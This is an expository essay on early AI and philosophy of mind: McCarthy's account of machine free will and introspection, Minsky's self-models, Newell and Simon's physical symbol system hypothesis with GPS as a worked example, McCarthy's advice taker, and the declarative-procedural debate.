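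On this account, two programs that behave alike may differ in whether they have free will. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing moves has it, but one that looks up each position in a table and plays the move listed there does not, even if it always makes the same moves. This is stricter than the 1979 definition and closer to what people usually mean by choosing. If the table program stored "I should play in the centre now" before it played there, and changing that conclusion would change its move, the 1979 definition would count the move as free, even though the program never considered another.

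### Minsky's self-models

McCarthy wanted to know what a robot should believe about its own choices, whereas Minsky had asked why people hold such confused and stubborn beliefs about theirs. Minsky published *Matter, Mind and Models* in 1965, after revising it since about 1954. The paper starts from a definition of a model, in which an object A* is a model of A for an observer to the extent that the observer can use A* to answer questions that interest him about A.

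A man who can answer questions about the world must have some model of it inside him. Since he is part of the world, this model includes a model of himself, which Minsky called M*. He uses M* to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is. To answer a broad question, such as what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M* itself, using a model of M* called M**.

Minsky thought M*, a man's model of himself, had roughly two parts, one for the body as a physical object and another for goals, meanings and social life. Keeping them apart is practical because physics is too remote from everyday events to explain why someone is offended. When we ask a man about his nature, he reports this division and says that he has a mind as well as a body. He can't explain how the two are connected, because the parts of the model overlap in ways that are hard to describe.

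Minsky explained the belief in free will by gaps in a person's model of himself. When a man considers how his mind works, he finds rules in some areas and none in others. He could suppose that chance governs the rest, but he dislikes being controlled by chance as much as by rules. So he postulates a third part, a will. He can say nothing definite about it, because whenever he notices a regularity in his choices, he moves it to the part that has rules. Minsky conjectured that the dislike begins in childhood, when we learn to recognise compulsion and resent it. When someone later tells us that laws control our behaviour, we resent the laws in the same way.

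Minsky expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are. He added that the strength of a person's or machine's conviction is evidence only about their model of themselves. But an incomplete self-model would not be enough to produce the conviction, because a machine could mark the gaps as unknown, as a weather forecaster does with rain three months ahead. By Minsky's own explanation, a machine would fill the gaps with a will only if it also resented being controlled, and he gave no reason why it would.

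Minsky and McCarthy both traced talk of the will to incomplete descriptions. Minsky thought the will in a self-model has essentially no content, and that someone who thoroughly understands a program feels no urge to ascribe volition to it. But McCarthy thought an organ of will might be a useful approximate concept even if no part of the brain corresponds to it. His definition of free action also applies when we understand the machine completely. The chess programmer knows every instruction, but the program's defence of the rook still depended on its belief.

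### Four levels of self-consciousness

McCarthy explained awareness as belief in certain sentences, so self-awareness is belief in sentences about oneself. He expected it to come in many kinds and described four levels:

1. The being can almost always observe or control certain facts about itself, such as the positions of its joints.
2. It has a term, *I*, for itself, and treats I as a lasting object with some of the same properties as other objects, such as a location.
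3. It regards I as an actor among others, so that the conditions that allow I to do something resemble those that allow others to do it.
4. It applies words such as "believes", "wants" and "can" to I, has beliefs about past situations and can imagine future ones.

At the lowest level of self-knowledge, a kitchen robot registers that its arm is raised. If it has a term for itself, it can work out that it is the object blocking the door. If it regards itself as an actor, it can infer from Ann's need for a key to the cupboard that it needs one too. At the highest level, it can conclude that it wrongly believed yesterday that the cupboard was empty. McCarthy had no strong arguments against requiring more than the lowest level. He did not want to require a body, since a computer might have its sensors and motors spread over many places.

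In McCarthy's terms, a machine *introspects* when it comes to have beliefs about its own mental state. A program does this in a simple way when it checks whether it has some piece of information and asks for it if not. Many operating systems also add up their own instructions every few minutes and compare the total with an earlier one to check that no fault has altered them. McCarthy thought introspection should be easier for programs than for people, because a program can inspect its entire memory. He thought programs did little interesting introspection because AI was still undeveloped.

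### Predicting and defying oneself

With enough free storage, a program can work out how it would react to a particular input. But no method can do this both correctly and quickly for every program. If the chess program had its predicted move before it had to play, it could play a different one. The Life robots couldn't compute their own future for the same reason. McCarthy concluded only that self-simulation is necessarily slow.

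Minsky saw no paradox in a machine that contains a complete description of itself. The machine could use the description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical case. It couldn't analyse every step while taking it, because it would never get past the first, but it could examine a recorded past state in full detail.

The program has to treat both moves as possible because it hasn't finished deciding, and it would have to do so even if its parts strictly obeyed physical laws. The argument about defiance does not show that the move was open in any deeper sense. A faster computer could run a copy of the program and predict its move correctly, provided nobody told the program the prediction in time for it to react.

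### Judging a machine's actions

McCarthy did not assume that a machine that acts freely deserves praise or blame. He thought the morality of a machine's actions probably had no simple behavioural definition and would need a second-order one, like the one he had proposed for belief. The theory would also need at least one axiom of morality that is not just a statement of physical fact, and an account of belief that gives meaning to statements such as "it believed the action would harm someone". It might also have to treat the machine as a member of some kind of society.

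If a household robot kicks a cat, and we accept the axiom that it is wrong to do what one believes will hurt an animal, then whether the robot did wrong is a factual question. It depends on whether the robot believed that the cat was in front of its foot, which we might learn by reading its memory. People could still reject the axiom. In his letter to Perlis, McCarthy separated this judgement from punishment. A child can call a robot bad for kicking her cat without having an opinion on whether we should punish robots or debug them.

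In 1979 McCarthy thought that no existing machine had the beliefs it would need for us to judge it morally, and that a machine might become an arbitrarily good problem solver without them. He also doubted that anyone should build machines that we could judge morally, or that might legitimately have rights, even once it became possible.

### A choice already settled

Philosophers who think that freedom and determinism exclude each other are called *incompatibilists*. They can state their objection about the chess program in three steps:

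1. Given the state of the world before anyone switched the program on, and the laws of nature, only one move was possible.
2. The program had no control over that earlier state or those laws.
3. So it had no control over its move.

McCarthy would call the chess program's move free because the program would have acted differently if it had believed that it shouldn't defend the rook. But its past had also determined what it believed, so it could not have moved differently with that past unchanged.

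McCarthy took the compatibilist side, on which an agent in a deterministic world can be free, and he wrote that he wouldn't try to console people who find determinism distressing. Readers whose philosophy forbade calling this real free will could call it imitation free will. He gave a good reason to care about it under either name. East Germany, he pointed out, denied its citizens choices, in the sense in which a program or a person can have more or fewer of them, but it never denied them the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

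This is a strong argument that choices matter, but it doesn't show that making choices is enough for responsibility. If a rival overwrites the program's conclusion with "I should resign now", the program resigns. It wouldn't have done so with a different belief, so by the 1979 definition it resigned freely. The later account avoids this result because the program did not arrive at the belief by comparing consequences. But if the rival tampered with the scores instead, and the program then compared them, its resignation would be free on the later account too. The incompatibilist can argue that the distant past determines our choices in the same way that the rival determined the program's.

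McCarthy discussed a similar human case. A man with schizophrenia believes that the CIA has planted a radio in his brain, and he kills someone he takes for a CIA agent. He may have compared the consequences of killing and not killing as he saw them, yet a court would find him not guilty by reason of insanity. McCarthy could accept the verdict because he thought that praise and blame require more structure than free will does. However, the incompatibilist was asking about the freedom that responsibility requires, and McCarthy mostly did not address that question.

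### Choosing the theory

The definition also seems to let us choose the answer by choosing the theory. If we describe the chess program only by its voltages, it has no beliefs to change, and McCarthy's question about its freedom can't arise. McCarthy hoped to separate the technical part of the problem from the controversial part. People may disagree about whether to accept a theory, but once they accept it, whether a particular action is free is a technical question.

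McCarthy and Hayes had argued that nature largely determines this choice. They imagined two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several interacting people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that the heads will stop interacting with each other when the meeting ends.

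McCarthy and Hayes used a counting argument to conclude that our division of the world into people and things is almost certainly objective. If we place a system's possible states in a grid, we can describe the system as two automata, one whose state is the row and another whose state is the column. For most systems, every such description needs a great many different signals between the two automata. A system that has one description with few signals is therefore very unlikely to have a second, really different one.

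They didn't work out the numbers, and the argument concerns systems picked at random from all possible ones, which our world may not resemble. It also helps little with free action, because that depends on how we divide a single person into parts, and those parts all interact closely.

In the letter to Perlis, McCarthy observed that treating a robot's or a person's motivation as unitary is simplest, but seems unrealistic for humans. If we treat a smoker's motivation as unitary, he lights a cigarette freely, because he concludes that he should. If we treat his craving as a separate component that can move his hand whatever he concludes, he may have been forced. We can test these theories by watching him on days when he has decided not to smoke, much as the ski instructors could use the film to settle their disagreement. If he always lights up anyway, the unitary theory is a poor one. If he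 only sometimes does, both theories may fit him about equally well. On McCarthy's account, there is then no further fact about whether today's cigarette was free. He accepted this sort of consequence because he thought all common-sense psychology consists of approximate theories, whose concepts "fall apart if examined too closely".

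## The physical symbol system hypothesis

McCarthy could ascribe a goal to a thermostat without pointing to any part that held it. Newell and Simon wanted to say more about the inside of the machine. In their Turing lecture, they defined a type of machine that builds and uses symbols, and proposed that anything with general intelligence, including people, is such a machine. If they were right, the statement that a program has a goal can describe something in the program's memory.

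### What counts as a symbol

Newell and Simon define a *symbol* as a physical pattern, such as a particular set of voltages in a computer's memory. An *expression* is a group of symbols in some physical relation, such as side by side. A *physical symbol system* is a machine with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, and so produces a collection of expressions that changes over time. Newell and Simon called it physical because engineers can build one, and because its symbols aren't limited to those people use, such as words.

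Suppose the airline's program stores the evening flight as the list (BOSTON EVENING 2), where 2 is the number of seats left. The symbol F1 is the address where that list begins, and the program also contains the list (LOWER F1).

An expression *designates* an object if having the expression enables the system to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. F1 designates the flight's list, because a process that has F1 can find the list, read the 2 and change it. (LOWER F1) designates a process that subtracts one from the list's last number. To *interpret* an expression is to carry out the process it designates. When the program interprets (LOWER F1), the flight's list becomes (BOSTON EVENING 1).

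Newell and Simon added five conditions, which they had time only to mention:

1. *A symbol can designate any expression.* The programmer could have used F1 for the list of passengers. This freedom applies only to single symbols, since what (LOWER F1) designates depends on its symbols and their arrangement.
2. *For every process the machine can carry out, some expression designates it.* If the machine can cancel a booking, it could store a list that designates cancelling.
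3. *The machine can create any expression and change it in any way.* It can extend the flight's list to (BOSTON EVENING 1 (ANN)). It can also rewrite (LOWER F1), which is part of its own program.
4. *Expressions are stable.* The 1 stays in the flight's list until some process changes it.
5. *The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.* The airline can keep adding flights.

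A thermostat fails most of these conditions. It can't create a new state or store a description of something it might do. General-purpose computers come close to meeting them all. Newell and Simon thought LISP, McCarthy's list-processing language, came closest if one regards the language itself as a machine. They said they were only setting out what people already knew or supposed about such systems.

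### A law like the cell doctrine

The *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" Newell and Simon meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, when we analyse it, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that we can organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. An ordinary office computer's lack of general intelligence therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, since nobody has organised the computer in the right way.

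Newell and Simon defined "general intelligent action" as action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, a system capable of it can behave in ways that suit its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition presupposes that the system has ends. Newell and Simon measured intelligence by success in achieving stated ends, but for most programs a person states them. They did not argue that a machine can have ends of its own, which fits Newell's remark that people in AI considered the question of machine purpose closed.

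Newell and Simon called the hypothesis a *law of qualitative structure* and compared it with the cell doctrine in biology, which holds that the cell is the basic building block of every living organism. Biologists could state this doctrine, and benefit greatly from it, before they knew much about the nucleus or the membrane. Similarly, the hypothesis identifies the type of system in which to look for intelligence and leaves the question of how that system is organised to later research.

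Newell and Simon also compared the hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, which remains important although germs do not cause every disease. This comparison is less apt because doctors can use the germ theory to decide what sort of cause to look for, even if they do not always find it. But a single generally intelligent system that was not a symbol system would refute the claim that only symbol systems can be generally intelligent.

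Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false, and said they knew no way to prove it by logic alone. The claim that a physical symbol system is sufficient for general intelligence is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed program was too small or badly organised. The claim that such a system is necessary is easier to refute, although they wrote that any intelligent system would prove "upon analysis" to be a symbol system, which allows a defender to keep looking for symbols in a system that seems to have none.

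### How a program holds a goal

The General Problem Solver (GPS) shows what a goal could be in such a system. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version that stored two main types of data structure: expressions for the objects it worked on and goals for the situations it "wishes to obtain". A formula in logic took up about 30 words of computer memory, but a goal took 100 to 150 because it also recorded information such as its type and GPS's attempts to achieve it. GPS worked on one goal at a time and, depending on the result, could return to the goal above or go down to a new subgoal.

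GPS had three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference between two objects, and to apply an *operator*, a rule that changes an object. It found differences by comparing objects, and a table listed the operators relevant to each difference. Newell and Simon called this method *means-ends analysis*.

The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a complete run from their 1972 book. GPS had to turn R·(¬P⊃Q), "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q∨P)·R, "Q or P, and R". It went as follows:

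1. GPS sets up the goal of transforming the starting formula into the target. It compares them and finds R on the left in one and on the right in the other. To reduce this difference, it sets up the goal of applying a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The formula fits the rule, and the result is (¬P⊃Q)·R.
2. It compares again. The left part of the formula has an "if–then" where the target has an "or". GPS picks a rule that exchanges an "or" for an "and" with suitable negations. The rule can't take an "if–then", so GPS would first have to get rid of the "if–then", which is what it was trying to do anyway. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than the one it came from.
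3. It tries another rule, which changes "if A then B" into "not A, or B". The two negations of P cancel out, giving (P∨Q)·R.
4. P and Q are still in the wrong order. GPS applies the swapping rule to the left part and gets (Q∨P)·R. It compares this with the target, finds them identical and stops.

The run used sixteen goals to make three changes to the formula. At the sizes Newell gave, the goals alone would have taken up between 1,600 and 2,400 words of memory.

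McDermott's renaming test is easy to apply to GPS, because Newell already called the attributes of goals G1, G25 and so on. Without the word "goal", GPS still has a structure that determines which rule it tries, leads to further structures of the same type, and stays in place after a failed attempt so that GPS can try another way. GPS also drops a subgoal when it is no easier than the goal above it, which is something people do with goals. This is better support for the word "goal" than the paranoid program gave for the word "belief".

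In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how you can look for something you don't know, and how you would recognise it if you found it. Newell and Simon answered that to state a problem, you need only a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. A chess player can test for checkmate without knowing any moves that lead to it. So a system can have the goal of finding something that it has never encountered and that may not exist.

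GPS set subgoals in order to produce (Q∨P)·R, but it had no further goal that producing the formula would serve. A separate part of the program, called the Experimenter, gave it the problem, and nothing else depended on whether it succeeded. A student working on the same formula, by contrast, may want to pass a course, and may give up if the building catches fire.

O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a programming textbook, quotes Simon's statement that "there are now in the world machines that think". Simon and Newell were more cautious in *Human Problem Solving*, an account of their theory as it stood in 1970, where they warned readers against attaching "magical meanings" to its terms. A reader who hears that a program "searches" may imagine a little man inside doing the searching. They said that words such as "memory" and "symbol structure" now had definitions exact enough to program, and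 that a program containing a magical instruction would not run.

This defends the words against the charge of vagueness. But if "goal" just means a data structure of the type described, GPS has goals by definition, and we learn nothing about whether people's goals are the same sort of thing. Newell and Simon needed evidence about people to learn that.

### The evidence from programs and people

Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence came from researchers' attempts to write programs that could do tasks that seemed to need it. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw in the mid-1950s, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. By 1975, other programs played chess against serious amateurs, interpreted scenes and handled some natural language, and Newell and Simon saw no sign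 yet of a limit to this progress.

They also openly acknowledged the programs' limits. Few performed at a professional level, and the best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL. Programs that had to see, hear speech or move about fell far short of human ability. Most new tasks took a large programming effort, and GPS handled only well-defined problems. The version in Newell's guide had a general core of 4,700 words and could work on two areas, logic and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Each area needed its own package of rules, differences and comparisons. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell increasingly worked on overcoming the inflexibility that kept these models from becoming a general theory.

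Success at separate tasks is reasonable evidence that symbol systems can do many things that need thought in people. It is weaker evidence that they can achieve general intelligence, because the difficult part may be moving between tasks that nobody has prepared. It is hardly evidence that intelligence requires a symbol system, because researchers who write only symbol-processing programs don't test whether other kinds could succeed.

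Their evidence for the necessity claim came from psychology. Simon and Newell described a cycle in which researchers write a program that can solve some problems people find hard, without using abilities that people lack, such as very fast arithmetic. They then collect detailed records of people solving the same problems, compare these with the program's behavior, and revise the program. Much of the record came from people thinking aloud as they worked. Newell and colleagues had said in 1958 that a program viewed as a theory describes one organism in one class of situations, and should predict which problems that organism will solve and how long each will take.

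The Logic Theorist matched people only roughly. As with a person, whether it solved a problem depended partly on which problems it had encountered before. It also searched selectively, exploring about 50 branches for a hard proof, where a blind search would have had to examine a number of possibilities with hundreds or thousands of digits. Simon and Newell admitted that its processes differed in important ways from those of human subjects, and that the claim that it explained how people think had rested on slender evidence.

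GPS improved on this by drawing on records of people thinking aloud. Newell and Simon reported that many of its basic mechanisms came from careful analysis of these records. When a subject says, "I need to get the R over to the other side", it is easy to see where GPS's differences came from. But a program built from such records has to match them to some extent. A fairer test would be to fix the program and then use it to predict how a new person will approach new problems, including the mistakes and dead ends.

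Newell and Simon's own account of human problem solving limits what a match between GPS and a student can show. They thought that people work on one thing at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory and take five to ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. Beyond that, they wrote, behaviour reveals little about the underlying system, which "might be almost anything" that meets these few specifications. They explained that an adaptive system's behaviour depends mostly on the task. If so, GPS and a student may take similar steps because the logic problem allows few sensible ones. A good match would then show that both solve problems by reducing differences, but not whether the student does it by manipulating symbols.

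Newell and Simon's remaining evidence was that no specific rival existed. They argued that Gestalt psychologists, who emphasised how people perceive a problem as a whole, and behaviourists had not shown how their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. Their theories were also vague enough to restate easily in terms of information processing. This criticism was fair, but the lack of a rival supports a theory only until somebody produces one, and the lecture did not discuss Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, networks of simulated neurons that had been learning to classify patterns since the late 1950s.

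Newell and Simon considered it an important empirical finding that brute force had come to look much less promising as a way to play good chess. They noted that grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the help of hardware that examined around 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue was a symbol system, so its win didn't contradict the main hypothesis, but it won by a method very unlike a grandmaster's.

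### From addresses to aeroplanes

Newell and Simon called designation "the physical relation that underlies meaning" and traced the idea to *list processing*, a 1956 programming technique that let a stored pattern serve as the address of another list. Earlier, logicians had treated symbols as meaningless tokens in a game, and the ones and zeros in Turing's machine stood for nothing. Newell and Simon recalled that colleagues asked which list finally held the data, and that these colleagues found it strange that there were only symbols that designated other symbol structures.

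An address gives access to a place in the same machine. F1 clearly designates the flight's list in this sense, but it is less clear that the list designates the flight. If the airline replaces the aeroplane with a smaller one and nobody updates the record, the program will keep selling seats that no longer exist. Its behaviour depended on the aeroplane only because clerks typed in the changes. If each seat had a sensor that reported to the program, this connection would not need clerks.

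So the definition allows an expression to designate something in the world, and whether it does depends partly on what surrounds the machine, as in McCarthy's definition of belief. But the definition has trouble with two kinds of case. The first is things that don't exist. If an airline announces a flight to Boston for next spring and then cancels it, people can still have beliefs about that flight, but no system can affect it or respond to it. Newell and Simon could say that the program has access to a description of the flight. That would explain what the program does, but the belief seems to be about a flight, not a description.

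The other difficulty is that a program's behaviour depends on too many things. If its seat count comes from a sensor, its behaviour depends on the seat, the sensor, the cable and the electricity supply, so under the definition the count could designate any of them. We say it designates the seat because that is what we want to know about. This is the same problem as with the candle and the thermostat.

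GPS avoided these difficulties because its problems consisted of formulas, and the letters P, Q and R in them did not need to stand for anything. Its goals designated formulas in its own memory. GPS is therefore a good example of a machine with goals about its own symbols, but not of one with goals about the world. Critics later argued that symbols need a further connection to the world to mean anything to the system that uses them, a requirement known as symbol grounding.

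### Symbols and signals

In 1994 David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon, objected that the hypothesis becomes much less interesting if any pattern of bits is a symbol. If symbols are no different from mere signals, they argued, the hypothesis only asserts that intelligence can be digitised. Physical symbol systems can carry out any computation, so only someone with a mystical view of the mind would deny that they are sufficient for intelligence. The claim that they are necessary also becomes trivial, since every intelligent animal has pathways that carry signals.

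Newell and Simon had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that a physical symbol system is a universal machine, and that people often argued from physical determinism that such a machine could reproduce any specified process. They said their hypothesis went "far beyond" this argument because it was about how intelligent systems are built. The five conditions give that claim some content. The high voltage in the fish-tank controller affects what the box does, but it is a signal and not a symbol, because the designer can't make it designate something else without rewiring the box, and the box can't combine it with other voltages into a new expression. The clause about behaving "in ways depending on the object" is broad enough to cover the voltage, so the other conditions are needed to exclude it.

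Rodney Brooks of MIT challenged the claim that intelligence requires symbols by building robots that navigated real surroundings without symbolic reasoning, and did so better than robots that relied on it. In his 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" he argued that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that can look for a door doesn't need to store its location.

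Brooks showed that much adaptive behaviour needs no symbols of Newell and Simon's type. His robots are not counterexamples to the hypothesis as worded, because it concerns action with human scope, and a robot that can only sense what is present would have trouble planning for a flight next month. Newell and Simon had also suggested that some of our superiority in perception comes from special-purpose parallel structures in the eye and ear. Someone who defends the necessity of symbols is therefore left with a narrower claim, that an agent needs them for whatever it can't handle through perception alone.

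The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human experts don't work through problems step by step, but rely on unconscious skills that nobody can capture in formal rules. Newell and Simon partly agreed, holding that a chess master often recognises what to do, using something like 50,000 stored patterns. But they disagreed with Dreyfus about what recognition is, and a master's report that a move simply looked right is compatible with both accounts.

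In a 2007 review of the hypothesis, Nils Nilsson, who had worked on AI since the 1960s, sorted the attacks into four groups. Critics claimed that symbols lack grounding, that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing, that the brain is not a computer, or that much of what looks like intelligence is mindless, as in an ant colony. Nilsson considered the claim about grounding mistaken but conceded more to the one about non-symbolic processing. He accepted that a symbol-manipulating computer can simulate any physical process as closely as we like, but thought that describing the simulation in terms of symbols might be "unmanageably cumbersome". This concession is serious for anyone who wants to know what a program's goals are, because the attraction of GPS was that its symbols and its goals were the same structures.

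### Whether neural networks are symbol systems

Newell and Simon's argument that their hypothesis had no rivals no longer works. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified images much more accurately than its competitors, and networks that learn from examples have since overtaken hand-written symbolic programs in many areas. Programmers don't write goals into these networks the way Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote them into GPS.

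A defender can reply that the networks run on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems. But then the symbols are the numbers in the network's matrices and the instructions for multiplying them, and Touretzky and Pomerleau's objection applies. The interesting question is whether the network itself, described by its patterns of activity, has symbols.

The network that learned to play Othello meets part of the definition of a physical symbol system. Its moves depend on its internal pattern for a black tile, so that pattern plausibly designates the tile. Whether the network meets the other conditions is much less clear. Its training fixed what each pattern does, so it can't reassign a pattern to designate something else. And no one has shown that, for each process the network can perform, it has a pattern that designates the process and that it could read to carry the process out.

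Language models are harder to classify because they produce text and then respond to it. A model can write a plan, revise it, and write a program that another part of the system runs. The text persists until something changes it, and the model can define a new word and then keep using it. A model that can access files and run code comes close to meeting all five conditions. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore say that these networks became capable of longer tasks by acquiring what GPS already had, a memory of expressions that they can read and change. A critic can answer that the network still determines what to write next, and that nobody has described that process as the manipulation of symbols.

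One relevant experiment would be to make a model answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. If it can still solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems, the written symbols are only a convenience, and anyone who claims that general intelligence needs symbols has to find them inside the network. If it can solve only familiar problems, that claim looks more plausible than it did when Brooks was building his robots.

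## Beliefs stored as explicit sentences

GPS kept its goals in memory as data structures that a programmer could print out and read. At about the same time, McCarthy (1960) proposed the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense*. This program would keep its beliefs in memory too, as sentences of logic. It would deduce conclusions from sentences stating facts and wishes, and carry out any conclusion that had the form of a command.

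The Logic Theorist also worked on formulas, but its methods for choosing what to do with them were built into the program. McCarthy wanted to write the methods as sentences too, so that someone could improve the program by telling it things, without knowing more about its inner workings than we need to know about a person's to instruct them. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what it already knows and whatever it is told.

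### Getting to the airport

McCarthy's example is the one that Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, in *Getting to the Airport*, call the oldest planning problem in AI. A man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The advice taker would hold these particular sentences:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)
- walkable(home), drivable(county)
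- want(at(I, airport))

It would also hold general rules. If I am at one of two things in a walkable place, I can walk to the other. The rule for driving is similar, except that the car must be at the starting point and I must be at the car. After I go somewhere, I am there. Two more rules apply to any plan. If one action leads from A to B and another from B to C, doing both leads from A to C. If a plan that starts from the present situation leads to something I want, I should do its first step.

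The deduction then goes as follows:

1. Home is walkable and contains the desk and the car, so from the desk I can walk to the car. I will then be at the car.
2. The county is drivable and contains home and the airport, and the car is at home. So if I am at the car, I can drive to the airport. I will then be at the airport.
3. So walking and then driving leads from the desk to the airport.
4. I want to be at the airport, so do(go(desk, car, walking)).

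The last line is a command, and the program acts when it deduces that line. If a neighbour has borrowed the car but the program still stores at(car, home), it sends the man out to an empty driveway. We can explain this error by a false belief and find that belief in memory as a specific sentence.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a proposed Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He attacked McCarthy's rule that "at" is transitive, so that if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. Bar-Hillel took "at" to mean something like "near", and nearness is not transitive. McCarthy replied that he had meant "at" only as a mnemonic for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it. The four steps above don't use the disputed rule.

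Bar-Hillel also pointed out that the man might do better to take a taxi, and that McCarthy had left out time. He said the decisive question was how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few it needed. McCarthy had only a tentative scheme, in which the program would look for facts filed under its exact goal, then under the more general goal of getting somewhere, and then under wanting anything at all. He expected any intelligence in the advice taker to lie in how it chose premises, since the routine that drew conclusions from them would be simple. A sentence that the program never retrieves has no effect on what it does, so the program's beliefs depend on more than its list of sentences.

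### Smith's two clauses

The deduction doesn't depend on what the words in the list mean to a reader, although anyone who reads the list will say that the program believes the car is at home. If we apply McDermott's test by replacing "car", "home" and "at" with G1, G2 and G3 throughout, the program goes through the same steps and ends with the same command, written with the new symbols.

Brian Cantwell Smith, then at MIT, made these two observations into a general claim in 1982. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, quotes it in two versions. According to the more careful one, any intelligent process in a machine will contain parts that meet two conditions:

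- Outside observers "naturally take" these parts to represent, in the form of propositions, the knowledge that the whole process exhibits.
- Whatever the observers read into them, the parts play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

"Formal" here means that the parts work by their shape, as a key opens a lock by the pattern of its teeth, even if nobody knows whose house it is. In the other version, Smith described the parts as "roughly linguistic", which makes his claim narrower than Newell and Simon's, since their symbols could form structures of any sort. In his dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982), Smith argued that one should analyse what a symbol stands for independently of the behaviour it produces, in order to relate the two coherently. The borrowed car shows why. The sentence at(car,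 home) still stands for the car's being at home and still leads the man to go outside, but the trip now fails because the sentence is false.

The case for calling a belief real is stronger if it meets both conditions than if it is merely useful to ascribe. McCarthy's user could test whether the time-sharing system believed his quota was gone only by seeing how the system behaved. With the advice taker, he could also delete just one sentence and see whether the program still sent the man to the car. Explicit storage also distinguishes programs that behave alike, such as the airline program that records a full flight and the one that runs out of tickets. One stored sentence can also serve many goals. If the man wants his umbrella and it is in the car, at(car, home) will help the program find it, whereas a thermostat's state always produces the same action.

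The two conditions are still too weak. The paranoid program's stored statements about the Mafia arguably meet both, since people read them as beliefs and they cause its replies, although the program never reasons from them. The first condition also depends on how observers interpret the sentences. Someone could take the airport sentences to describe a board game in which a counter called I moves between squares, and every deduction would still be correct. We prefer to read them as being about a car and a county because of how people use the program.

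### Facts or procedures

In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers disputed whether to store knowledge as sentences. The *declarative* approach stores knowledge as facts from which a general routine draws conclusions, while the *procedural* approach stores it in programs that apply it. McCarthy had already listed advantages of each. A procedure runs faster and assumes nothing about what the machine already knows. Declarative sentences can combine with earlier knowledge and have logical consequences, and their meaning depends much less on their order, so the instructor can add to them later.

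The declarative side depended on having a good general routine. Newell (1980) recalled in *The Knowledge Level* that Alan Robinson's 1965 *resolution* method, designed for machines to prove theorems, convinced many people that they had one. Within about five years it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard, or handle other problems such as planning a robot's actions. Researchers turned to new programming languages with goals and search built in, under the slogan "uniform procedures will not work". Goldstein and Papert stated the procedural view in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, where they based intelligence on using large amounts of diverse knowledge in procedural ways, instead of on a few uniform principles.

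The philosopher Robert Cummins later reported that the dispute "died for want of an issue", since everyone decided that the choice depended on what was convenient for the programmer. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, reopened it with the example of a program that diagnoses faulty appliances. The program could contain either of these:

- *Fact:* If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.
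- *Rule:* If the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in.

Many people regarded the rule and the fact as the same knowledge in different forms. Cummins disagreed, because a program with the rule can act on it directly, while a program with the fact has to work out what to do. The second program will be slower and make different mistakes, but if we tell it that we have unplugged the kettle, it can conclude that the kettle won't start. The first program can't, because its rule applies only after a failure.

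The program may have the rule in memory, where it can consult it, or the rule may be one of the program's instructions. According to Cummins, a program doesn't believe its instructions but merely executes them, as a rubber band executes "if pulled, then stretch". The text of the instructions may well be on the computer's disk, but the system that runs the program reads that text, and the program doesn't. In Cummins's view, the main requirements for a state to be a belief are that it represents the world and that the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence.

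### The survey of 1980

Smith had earlier tried to find out what his colleagues thought they were doing when they represented knowledge. He and Ronald Brachman planned a special issue of a newsletter on the subject, and Smith published their long questionnaire in *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?* (1978).

Several of its questions concern belief. One was whether the existence of a structure in the respondent's system implied that the proposition it represented was taken to be true. Another was how the system would record that the thesis of a certain paper is that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. To record this, the system must represent the claim that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, but it may have no belief about whether they were. A stored sentence is therefore not automatically a belief. The same is true in the advice taker, where want(at(I, airport)) contains at(I, airport),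 which the program doesn't believe.

The questionnaire also asked what represents what. The data structures, the program that works on them, or the resulting behaviour might do the representing, and they might represent the world, a person's thinking, the language people use, or knowledge in the abstract. Someone who thinks that data structures represent the world will look for beliefs in memory, while someone who thinks that the whole behaviour represents a person's thinking need not expect to find any there.

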